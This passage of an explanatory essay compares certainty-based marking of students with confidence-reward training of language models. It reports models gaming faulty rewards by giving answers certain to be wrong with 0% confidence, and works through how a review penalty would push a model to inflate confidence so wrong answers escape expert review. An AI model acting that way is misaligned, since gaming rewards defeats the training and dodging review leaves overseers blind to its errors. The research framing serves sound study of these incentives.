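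Confidence reports can also show which errors are dangerous. *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information* (Tweed, Stein and colleagues, 2017) recorded how certain 330 fifth-year medical students were of their answers in an exam that counted. According to Rashidi and colleagues, wrong answers given with high certainty were more likely to be unsafe in practice than those given with less certainty. A medical school could have good reason to look for such answers even if doing so did not affect the reliability of its marks.

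### Does practice improve calibration?

Gardner-Medwin wrote in 1995 that self-assessment trains students to judge their confidence correctly. His later exam records show that most UCL students were well calibrated after practising, but the records don't measure their calibration beforehand. He reports that students often received negative bonuses in online self-tests because of confident errors, whereas exam bonuses were typically between 2% and 5%. The difference may reflect better calibration, though students probably also knew more by the time they took the exams.

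Learning the subject can make a student look better calibrated even if her judgement hasn't changed. Suppose she always chooses level 3 without considering how sure she is. At the start of the course she gets 60% of her answers right, so she looks badly overconfident and loses an average of 0.6 marks per answer. By the end she gets 90% right, so level 3 is the right choice and she no longer looks overconfident.

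This makes the results from Barcelona difficult to interpret. Remesal, García-Mínguez and colleagues (2024), in *Certainty-Based Self-Assessment in Higher Education*, gave students in six courses three voluntary tests, about a month apart, with ten questions and the UCL marks. Only 258 of the 1,407 students who started completed all three tests and a questionnaire. Their average scores, out of a maximum of 30, depended on how much higher education they already had:

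| Previous education | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| One degree | 4.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| More than one degree, or postgraduate study | 6.8 | 7.5 | 11.9 |

The two more experienced groups gave more answers that were both confident and right in the third test. They may have become better at judging themselves, learned more about the subject or both. The study had no comparison group and didn't report calibration separately.

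Students without a degree mostly chose low certainty in the third test. Remesal and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to avoid negative marks, in which case their reports were not honest. They may also have wanted a familiar mark out of 10, which ten answers at level 1 produce, or they may have put in less effort, since their average time fell from about 5.2 minutes in the second test to 4.4 in the third. Practice can therefore teach students to avoid risk as well as to judge themselves better.

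A more controlled study, *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019), tested whether confidence reports help students learn. It followed 389 first-year students on a cell biology course in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Each student completed thirteen computer exercises, only one of which asked for confidence reports. For about half the students this was the exercise on chromatin, the material that packages DNA, and for the others it was the one on DNA replication, so each group served as a comparison for the other.

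Neither group did significantly better in the final exam on the topic it had practised with confidence reports. Students who made confident errors saw a message telling them to consult an instructor, but they asked for help no more often than the others. Their conversations with instructors lasted longer, with a median of 110 seconds compared with 90.

The study could easily have missed a small benefit. Students used confidence reports in a single exercise, usually working in pairs or groups of three, and the exam had only five questions on one topic and six on the other. Hendriks and colleagues also measured exam scores rather than calibration. They note that most earlier research compared results before and after a course module among students who had all given confidence reports. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of the reports from the effect of the teaching. Luetsch and Burrows's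 *Certainty rating in pre-and post-tests of study modules* (2016) made such a comparison in an online pharmacy course.

### What students think of it

Surveys have produced very different results:

| Survey | How students used the method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UCL, 1998 | Optional coursework | 67% rated it useful or very useful |
| Queensland, 2012 | Practice tests | About 60% appreciated its benefits |
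| Iran, 2015 | Trial exam | 81% wanted it in future exams |
| Nijmegen, 2019 | One course exercise | 43% wanted it again and 33% did not |
| Ljubljana, 2022 | Optional revision test | 94% found it useful and 78% found it fair |
| Tehran, 2025 | Exams that did not affect progression | 49% thought it fair for final scores |

Issroff and Gardner-Medwin conducted the UCL survey, and Gardner-Medwin quotes one student as finding it "quite a shock to get a -6". Some of the differences between surveys probably come from the questions, since it is easier to call a revision tool useful than an exam fair. Who replied also matters, as the Ljubljana results come from only 49 students and the Nijmegen results from 159 of the 389 who took part. Smrkolj and colleagues also suggest that their students were unusually grateful for feedback because they had so little of it during the pandemic.

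None of these surveys followed an exam that counted towards a degree. In Ljubljana, several students said that confidence marks in such exams would make them more stressed, and many thought the method suitable only for revision.

Time was a common complaint. Schoendorfer and Emmett, as cited by Smrkolj and colleagues, found that 67% of students in Queensland took longer to complete the tests and 30% considered thinking about certainty a waste of time. A quarter of the students in Nijmegen disliked the extra mouse clicks, but most of those who didn't want to use the method again doubted it would help them study. Only 23% of all respondents expected it to improve their exam scores.

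Other complaints were about fairness. Students in Ljubljana worried that the bonus would penalise people who are too self-critical, and that ambiguous questions would make them less certain of answers they knew. Some in Tehran objected to the "double jeopardy" of being penalised both for being wrong and for being too confident. Two-thirds of respondents there wanted no penalty even for wrong answers given with high certainty. Without that penalty, every student would do best to always claim high certainty, which would make their certainty reports useless.

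### Why so few institutions use it

In 2006 Gardner-Medwin called it a puzzle that students embraced the method readily while teachers hardly used it. At UCL, he says, students did much to spread it through the medical science courses. He blames misconceptions among teachers. Some fear that the method favours certain personalities or groups, although he found that the relationship between confidence marks and accuracy was almost identical across ethnic groups at UCL. Others think it is meant to boost students' self-confidence, but it may lower their confidence by showing them that they have been relying on hunches. He also rejects the view that only right answers matter, arguing that a lucky guess isn't knowledge and that a firm misconception is worse than admitted ignorance.

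Hendriks and colleagues put more emphasis on software. They had to write a laborious script to add confidence reports to two existing exercises, and in 2019 the only system they knew of that fully supported the method was one developed at UCL. This explanation has become less convincing. Moodle already offered certainty-based marking in 2013, although the bonus scoring needed extra code, and the teachers in Ljubljana used Moodle's version. *Certainty-based marking in multiple-choice assessments in physiology* (2025) describes how Suryavanshi and Nayak built their own web-based test by telling the AI assistant Claude 3.5 what the test should do. Yet only one of the students who completed the first questionnaire in Ljubljana had come across the method before.

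Rashidi and colleagues argue that UCL's heavy penalties discourage students from claiming high certainty, and they want more evidence before universities replace conventional marking. Smaller penalties, however, would make level 3, the highest certainty level, the best choice even for students with a lower chance of being right. The call for more evidence is harder to dismiss, because the best reliability figures come from one medical school and the method's own designer.

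The most common concern among students who left comments in Ljubljana was that someone with fewer right answers could get a better grade. Suppose Eve gets 16 out of 20 right, choosing level 3 every time, and earns 24 marks. Finn gets only 15 right but earns 35, because he chooses level 3 for ten answers that are all right and level 1 for the other ten, of which five are right. The bonus system narrows the gap, but Finn still scores higher, with 82.5% to Eve's 80%. Gardner-Medwin would say that Finn deserves the higher mark because he knew which of his answers he could rely on. An exam board that adopts the method has to be willing to defend that result to Eve, especially if it makes her fail.

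## What happens when language models are given confidence rewards

An examiner can tell students how their confidence affects their marks but can't make them act on it. A developer can put the same information in a language model's prompt, but can also train the model with a confidence reward. In experiments, such training has made small models' stated confidence much more accurate, usually while they still answered nearly as many questions correctly. But models trained with some rewards based on proper scoring rules have learned to give answers that are certain to be wrong.

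### Putting the marking scheme in the prompt

JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, deducts marks for wrong answers, so candidates must judge which questions to leave blank. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) gave several language models 515 maths, physics and chemistry problems from the exam. GPT-4 did best, but its performance dropped when the researchers added the marking scheme to the prompt.

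GPT-4's consistency across repeated attempts was still a useful guide to how reliable its answers were. The researchers asked it each question several times and measured confidence as the share of attempts that agreed, so seven matching answers out of eight would give 88%. They kept only the answers above a cut-off, which put GPT-4's score in the top 10% to 20% of human candidates in the 2023 exam. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

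Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding a confidence target *t* to each question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and would explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 - *t*).

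If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns it an average of:

*p* - (1 - *p*) × *t*/(1 - *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than *t*, the confidence target. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75%, the formula gives 3 points, although the paper prints 2. With a penalty of 2, a model should answer whenever it is more than 67% sure, which doesn't match the stated target of 75%.

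The proposal is a form of negative marking in which the instructions state the break-even point, or confidence target. Kalai and colleagues argue that if the target is unstated, a cautious model will do best under heavy penalties and a bold one under light penalties. If the target is stated, the same model can do best under both by changing how often it answers. Testers could check whether a model does this by setting the same questions with several targets. As the target rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and a larger share of its answers should be right. The paper reports no such test and leaves open whether existing models would pass one.

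In a similar test, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, asked several commercial models to answer 100 very hard maths problems and state their confidence. (This is not the Wu of the Hasselt study.) They then discarded every answer whose confidence was below a target. With a target of 90%, at least 90% of the remaining answers should have been right. But accuracy rose slowly as the target increased and fell short of the highest targets. GPT-5 and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, were right more often when they stated higher confidence, while most of the others were right almost as often when they stated low confidence as when they stated high confidence.

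That test measured whether stated confidence was accurate. A model told this in advance might have chosen differently. The commercial models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

In training, the developer uses the marks to change the model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model write out its reasoning, give an answer, discuss what might be wrong with that answer and state a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

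This is the quadratic rule for exams. If *q* is the stated confidence and *p* is the chance of being right, the expected reward is again highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*².

Because *p*² rises with *p*, a model whose confidence is accurate always has a higher expected reward when its answer is more likely to be right. Replacing an answer that has a 30% chance of being right with one that has a 60% chance raises the expected reward from 0.09 to 0.36. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets a reward of 0 at best.

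Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, freely available model. They trained one copy on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 maths problems.

They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band. The overall error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The table gives it in percentage points.

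| Reward used in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 53 | 56.1% | 39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 72.9% | 26 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 72.7% | 10 |

Training with the confidence reward produced almost as many right answers as training for correctness alone, with much smaller calibration errors. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness claimed 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer, while the model trained with the confidence reward used the whole scale. Discrimination also improved. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the model trained with the confidence reward had about a 69% chance of giving the right one higher confidence, compared with 50%, which is no better than chance, for the model trained only for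 correctness.

Asking a model to consider its doubts had much less effect than training it with the confidence reward. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to discuss its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. When they told the model trained with the confidence reward to skip that discussion, its error rose from 3 points to 9, still far below 34.

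They also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Accuracy was again 62.1%, but the calibration error was 31 points. Such a reward can only train a model to recognise whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, so it does not train it to distinguish 60% from 95%.

The improvement varied by model. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell from 38 points to 9 for OLMo 2, another small model, but only from 36 to 23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

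These figures measure how accurate a model's confidence reports are, but they don't show whether the reports honestly express a belief the model has. Researchers can test this indirectly by checking whether the reports are consistent. If a model gives different answers to a question with only one right answer, its confidence in them should total no more than 100%. A model that reports 70% confidence in each of two contradictory answers can't be reporting one coherent set of beliefs. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA, but often higher on unfamiliar questions.

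### Why a logarithmic reward can favour wrong answers

It would be natural to expect any proper scoring rule to work as well as the Brier score. But Damani and colleagues proved that adding a correctness reward to a logarithmic rule can make a worse answer pay more. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 - *q*). The best report for a given answer is still *q* = *p*, and the expected reward is then:

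*p* + *p* × ln *p* + (1 - *p*) × ln(1 - *p*)

At *p* = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 - 0.69, or about -0.19. If the model writes an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, its reward is ln 1, which is 0. The model therefore scores higher on average by giving the wrong answer, even though it had an even chance of getting the question right.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
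|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (certain error) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | -0.08 | -0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | -0.12 | -0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | -0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

With the logarithmic reward, a model earns more on average by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with zero confidence, than by making an honest attempt whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. The Brier score has the same problem if the developer gives it too much weight. If its weight is doubled, the sure wrong answer earns more whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

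To avoid this problem, a reward must give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. The UCL marks meet this condition, since a right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 at the three levels and a wrong one earns 0, -2 or -6. The logarithmic reward fails at 20% confidence, where a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.2, or -0.61, and a wrong one earns ln 0.8, or -0.22. A model that accurately reports 20% confidence would therefore lose reward by making its answer slightly more likely to be right.

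I call such an answer a deliberate error because the reward favours it for being wrong. I make no claim about what the model intends. The model states 0% confidence in these answers and is never right, so its confidence reports are perfectly accurate. A developer who looked only at calibration would think the training had succeeded.

### When models learned to give up

Damani and colleagues first looked for deliberate errors in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer -1 with 0% confidence if it was very unsure. After training with the Brier-based reward, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 2 points. With the logarithmic reward, it answered -1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of 0%.

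The prompt had made the deliberate error easy to find. With the same logarithmic reward on HotpotQA, the model kept trying to answer. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its calibration error was 7 points, compared with 62.1% and 3 points for the Brier-based reward.

Tan, Lin and colleagues found that models also make deliberate errors when answering ordinary test questions (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026). They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, and on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

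| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the two faulty rewards caused the largest proportional losses on hard questions, as the theory predicts. The logarithmic reward caused larger losses than the doubled Brier score, which fits its higher break-even point. By the end of training, some models were answering "Unknown" and stating 0% confidence.

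But the incentive doesn't fully explain the results, because training doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty, although the model must have had a good chance of solving some of the problems. Perhaps it learned to give up early in training, before it was good enough for honest attempts to earn more reward. On another set of maths problems, BigMath, accuracy on hard questions fell only from 32.3% to 27.5% with the logarithmic reward, even though giving up would have earned more reward on most of them.

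Giving the logarithmic score less weight removed the problem. When Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, an honest attempt earned more reward on average than an answer certain to be wrong, as long as the attempt had more than about a 1.3% chance of being right. The model got 53.3% of the easy DeepMath problems right.

### Safe rewards can still affect accuracy

Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 - *q*) for a wrong one. Karlsson and Lunander designed the same scheme for exams, except that they added a constant to the penalties. Under this reward, a model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose. It lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only about 2 percentage points, but on the easy DeepMath problems accuracy was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% under the correctness-only reward.

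One possible reason is that this reward rises little when the model improves on problems it usually gets wrong. Suppose the model's confidence is accurate and its chance of being right rises from 10% to 20%. The expected reward rises by 0.10 with the correctness-only reward, 0.03 with the Brier-based one and less than 0.02 with this one. If its chance rises from 80% to 90%, the gains are 0.10, 0.17 and 0.19. The rule that gave extra weight to reliable knowledge in an exam may therefore slow the training of a model that still has most of the subject to learn.

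The choice of reward also affected whether the remaining errors in confidence were too high or too low. Under the Brier-based reward, overstating confidence by 20 percentage points lowers the model's average reward by 0.04, the same as understating it by 20. Under the Karlsson and Lunander rule, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.13 by claiming 90% and only 0.05 by claiming 50%.

Tan and colleagues compared proper rewards that differed in how heavily they penalised overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The best report is the same under all of them, but models tended to be more overconfident after training with rewards that penalised overconfidence less. The pattern held in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B, except when Qwen3-4B trained on DeepMath and gave many answers in an invalid format. A developer who can't train a model to report its confidence perfectly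 can therefore still influence whether it errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

### Scoring confidence after the answer is fixed

Developers can also prevent deliberate errors by training a model's confidence but not its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. They rewarded only the confidence, using a logarithmic rule that capped the penalty. The training treated the answer as fixed, so the model couldn't earn more by changing it.

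When Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was trained on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, its calibration error fell from 35 points to 2, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. Three other small models ended with larger calibration errors, of 9 to 15 points, but their accuracy didn't fall either.

A simpler method did almost as well on the same test. The researchers trained a small separate program, called a probe, to predict from Llama's internal activity whether an answer was right. The probe also had a calibration error of 2 points, but its discrimination was slightly worse, at 82%. This suggests that the model already contained information about how reliable its answers were, and that the confidence reward trained it to report that information.

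Damani and colleagues tested two ways of rewarding confidence alone on HotpotQA. When they let a Brier-only reward change the whole response, accuracy fell to 0%. When they let it change only the discussion of uncertainty and the stated confidence, accuracy was 62.0%, but the calibration error was 8 points and discrimination was 53%. Rewarding correctness and confidence together had given a calibration error of 3 points and discrimination of 69%. The researchers suggest that the two goals may help each other, or that a model already trained only for correctness may be a poor starting point.

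### Training a model to follow stated targets

Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to follow the instructions that Kalai and colleagues propose. For each maths problem, they chose a random target between 0% and 100%, stated it in the prompt and based the training reward on the matching penalty. They used Qwen3-4B, about half the size of the models in most of Damani and colleagues' experiments.

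The model didn't learn to adjust to the target. It refused about as often at low targets as at high ones, and it refused too often even at 0%, where a guess could only help. At 100%, it still gave some wrong answers. Wu and colleagues think the constantly changing targets made the reward too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

Their solution was to ask for a confidence report instead and apply the targets afterwards. If the model states 70%, the training program treats it as answering at every target up to 70% and refusing at every higher one. The program then rescales the rewards so that the penalties can't become extremely large, and averages them over all targets. If every target is equally likely, the result is *2q* - *q*² for a right answer and -*q*² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward Damani and colleagues used.

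This worked much better. On problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition, the model got 75.5% right, compared with 70.5% after training for correctness alone. Its calibration error was 3 points instead of 22, on a slightly different measure that smooths out the bands. On the 100 harder problems that Wu and colleagues gave the commercial models, accuracy was 39.5% instead of 36.1%, and the error was 18 points instead of 56.

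On the harder problems, Wu and colleagues' small model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5. Their claim that it surpassed leading commercial models at judging uncertainty is true of this measure, called discrimination. But GPT-5 had a slightly lower calibration error, 16 points, and solved 68% of the problems. GPT-5 also had no special training for this test, whereas the small model had trained on maths problems with the same kind of confidence report.

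### How reward normalisation can cause overconfidence

A training method can undo the incentive that a proper rule creates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model generate several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

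Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that dividing by the standard deviation can make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of a model's responses report 70% while the other half report 90%. With a logarithmic reward, the two reports do almost equally well on average:

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
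| Reward for reporting 70% | -0.36 | -1.20 | -0.53 |
| Reward for reporting 90% | -0.11 | -2.30 | -0.54 |
| 90% report, minus the group average | 0.13 | -0.55 | -0.01 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | 1.00 | -1.00 | 0.60 |

Before the division, the 90% report gains a little when the event happens and loses about four times as much when it doesn't. The division makes the gain and the loss equal. Training then strongly favours the 90% report, because the event happens more often than not. The proper rule then works like the exam scheme with equal gains and losses, under which a student should claim full confidence whenever her chance of being right is above 50%.

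Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern in an experiment with synthetic data whose true probabilities they knew. With the division, the model reported the highest available probability for every event with a chance above 50% and the lowest for every event with a chance below 50%. Its calibration error was 24 points with the division and 0.2 points without it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether altering a particular gene would strongly affect cells. The calibration error was 29 points with the division and 4 without it. Judged only by whether each prediction was on the right side of 50%, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

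These models predicted outside events, and the effect may differ when a model reports confidence in its own answers. Some responses in a group may then be right and others wrong, which changes the standard deviation. But if all the responses give the same answer, dividing by the standard deviation distorts the reward in the same way. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out this division, so their results don't show how well a confidence reward works with standard GRPO.

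### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A model could learn how often it is right on one kind of question without learning this for other kinds, so researchers also tested the trained models on subjects and formats that weren't in the training. In the table, each arrow runs from a comparison model to the model trained with a confidence reward.

| Trained on | Tested on | Comparison model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
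|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | Trained for correctness only | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 |
| Maths | Five other tests | Trained for correctness only | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49 → 25 |
| TriviaQA | Medical exam questions | Before training | 50.7% → 51.6% | 45 → 11 |
| TriviaQA | Common-sense questions | Before training | 68.6% → 71.6% | 28 → 29 |
| Maths | SimpleQA, obscure facts | Before training | 6.2% → 5.8% | 82 → 46 |

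The first two rows come from Damani and colleagues, the next two from Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and the last from Wu and colleagues. The confidence reward greatly reduced the calibration error in four of the five comparisons, although the remaining error was much larger than on familiar questions. On the common-sense questions, the calibration error didn't improve, but discrimination rose from 54% to 64%.

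An easy test can also make an overconfident model look well calibrated. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correctness gave confidence ratings of 85% to 100% on everything. It looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions only because it got about 90% of them right.

Damani and colleagues saw one large fall in accuracy on unfamiliar questions, in a version of the model that they had shown 500 examples of how to discuss uncertainty before the maths training. Its confidence became more accurate, but it got only 43.8% of unfamiliar questions right, compared with 52.5% for the model rewarded only for correctness. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a habit formed on maths problems rather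 than from the confidence reward.

On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues' small model got fewer than 6% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 46 points. With so few correct answers, an error that large means the model was still far too confident. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration as on a par with that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Gemini's error was close, at 45 points, but Grok's was 31.

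## Which lessons carry over from students to trained models

The arithmetic of a proper marking scheme is the same for a student and a language model. But the scheme leads to honest reports only if certain assumptions hold, and training can violate those assumptions in ways an exam doesn't.

| Assumption | Student in an exam | Model in training | Evidence about models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest average mark decides the report | Fails if she fears losses or wants to protect a pass | Roughly holds, unless the training method distorts the rewards | Experiments show both |
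| The belief comes before the report | Usually holds | May fail, because training can change the answer and the report together | Experiments show changed answers, but the effect on internal evidence is mostly inferred |
| The report affects only the mark | Usually holds | Fails if the report also triggers a review that changes the reward | Shown for a model given incentives in a prompt, inferred for training |

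### Risk attitudes and average reward

A student who is 90% sure may choose level 2 because she dislikes the thought of losing 6 marks. Training adjusts a model over many thousands of rewarded answers, so a rare loss of 6 marks should count only in proportion to how often it happens. Remedies for caution in students therefore have little use in training. For example, rewarding cautious people with lottery tickets can make them report their confidence honestly, but using lottery tickets in training would only add noise to a model's rewards.

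However, some training methods don't maximize the average reward. Standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, makes a model behave like a student who hardly minds losing 6 marks. Bereket and Leskovec also tried PPO and RLOO, two common methods that don't divide rewards this way. In the gene experiment, both produced models about as well calibrated as those from GRPO without the division.

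*AlphaBet* (2026) reports the same problem in a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained to forecast events. With either a Brier or a logarithmic reward, the division made the probabilities too extreme but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right. A developer can correct this by changing the training program, but an examiner can't remove a student's fear of losing marks.

### Why good calibration does not prove honesty

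A student usually has some belief about her answer before she chooses a confidence level. The marks may lead her to misreport that belief, but they don't change what she remembers from the lecture. Researchers can therefore use payments to try to learn what people believe. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people could win $5 under a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Over 5,220 answers, they were right 66% of the time, and their stated confidence averaged 70%.

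Payments for confidence can also affect people's answers, a problem that *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) examines. This mechanism avoids the problem on a multiple-choice question. An honest person's chance of winning the prize is (1 + *p*²)/2, where *p* is the chance that her answer is right. She wins 62.5% of the time when *p* is 50% and 82% when it is 80%, so she still does best by giving the answer she thinks most likely.

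Training can change much more, because it alters the model that produces the answers. The deliberate errors in the previous section are the clearest example. Training could also produce well-calibrated confidence reports that don't depend on the model's evidence for a particular answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always states its overall accuracy, as Ana did in the first section's example.

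Such a model would have no discrimination, so a developer could easily spot it. A model that had learned to report 90% confidence on every geography question and 60% on every chemistry question would be harder to spot. If those figures matched its accuracy in each subject, it would be calibrated and would tend to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Yet it would report 90% on a geography question even if its internal activity contained clear signs of doubt.

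### Testing whether reports reflect internal evidence

One way to estimate a model's internal confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) did this with 13 models on 11 datasets to test whether a phrase such as "I think" stood for a consistent level of confidence, even if not the level a human reader would expect. For each model, they calculated the average agreement for each phrase, then used it to predict agreement on new questions.

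The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on other datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26. Leclercq objected to verbal scales because people understand the same words differently, and in this study even a single model used the same words differently from one task to another. The study didn't test models trained with a confidence reward, which might use numbers more consistently.

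Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also an imperfect measure of belief. A model may repeat a common misconception every time, or vary its answers for reasons unrelated to doubt. Matta and colleagues tested agreement with two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" If the model learns who the director is, only one step remains, so logically its confidence shouldn't fall. In their main experiment, with a Qwen model, confidence measured by agreement fell on 31% of such questions. Either the model's beliefs were incoherent or agreement didn't measure them properly.

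The model's stated confidence broke this rule on only 5% of questions, but mainly because it was almost always close to 100%. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, the confidence levels it stated for them added up to a total that differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points on average.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used probes to predict confidence from the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The activity explained 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. The two predictions were largely independent, so stated confidence seems to reflect only part of the information inside the model.

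The same activity was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, scoring right answers higher than wrong ones only 59% of the time. A model could therefore report its internal evidence faithfully and still be inaccurate, just as an honest student can be wrong about what she knows.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's internal activity and see how its stated confidence changes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) strengthened or weakened a pattern associated with high confidence, and stated confidence rose or fell roughly in proportion. In this test, the model only stated its confidence and did not solve the problem. The result therefore identifies a pattern that produces the stated confidence, but doesn't show that the pattern tracks the evidence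 for an answer.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers swap a model's internal states between questions. If they copy the state from a question that is easy for the model into its processing of a hard one, and its stated confidence rises to match, the copied state must influence its stated confidence. Running this test before and after training with a confidence reward would help show whether the reward strengthened this influence or only taught the model typical confidence levels for each subject.

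A simpler check is to test a model on new kinds of question, since a habit learned on one subject may fail on another. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with a confidence reward, and it was much less well calibrated on other tests. They also trained a separate model to judge the answers of one rewarded only for correctness. The judging model's calibration error rose from 7 points on HotpotQA to 24 on other tests. A developer using either approach would need to test calibration again before relying on it for new kinds of question.

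### When low confidence triggers a review

In an exam, a student's confidence report affects only her mark. A developer may also use a model's confidence reports to send low-confidence answers to a human expert for review. If the review then affects the model's reward, honest reporting may no longer be the model's best strategy, even under a proper marking scheme.

Suppose a developer trains a model with the UCL marks and sends every level 1 answer to an expert. The expert's time is expensive, so the developer deducts 0.5 marks for each review. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, level 1 now earns an average of *p* - 0.5 instead of *p*. Level 2 still earns 4*p* - 2, so the two are equal when:

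*p* - 0.5 = 4*p* - 2

This gives *p* = 0.5, so the first threshold falls from 67% to 50%. Answers with a 50% to 67% chance of being right move up to level 2 and are no longer reviewed. At a 60% chance, about 40 of every 100 answers would be wrong, and no expert would see them. On true/false questions, where the preferred answer always has at least a 50% chance, level 1 would never be better than level 2, so reviews could stop altogether.

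Now suppose the review carries no penalty. The expert corrects the answer, and the model gets 1 mark whatever it wrote. Level 2 is then better only when 4*p* - 2 is more than 1, so the threshold rises to 75%.

| Chance of being right | Level 1, review has no effect | Level 1, review costs 0.5 marks | Level 1, review guarantees 1 mark | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | -0.30 | 1.00 | -1.20 | -4.20 |
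| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | -1.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | -0.60 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
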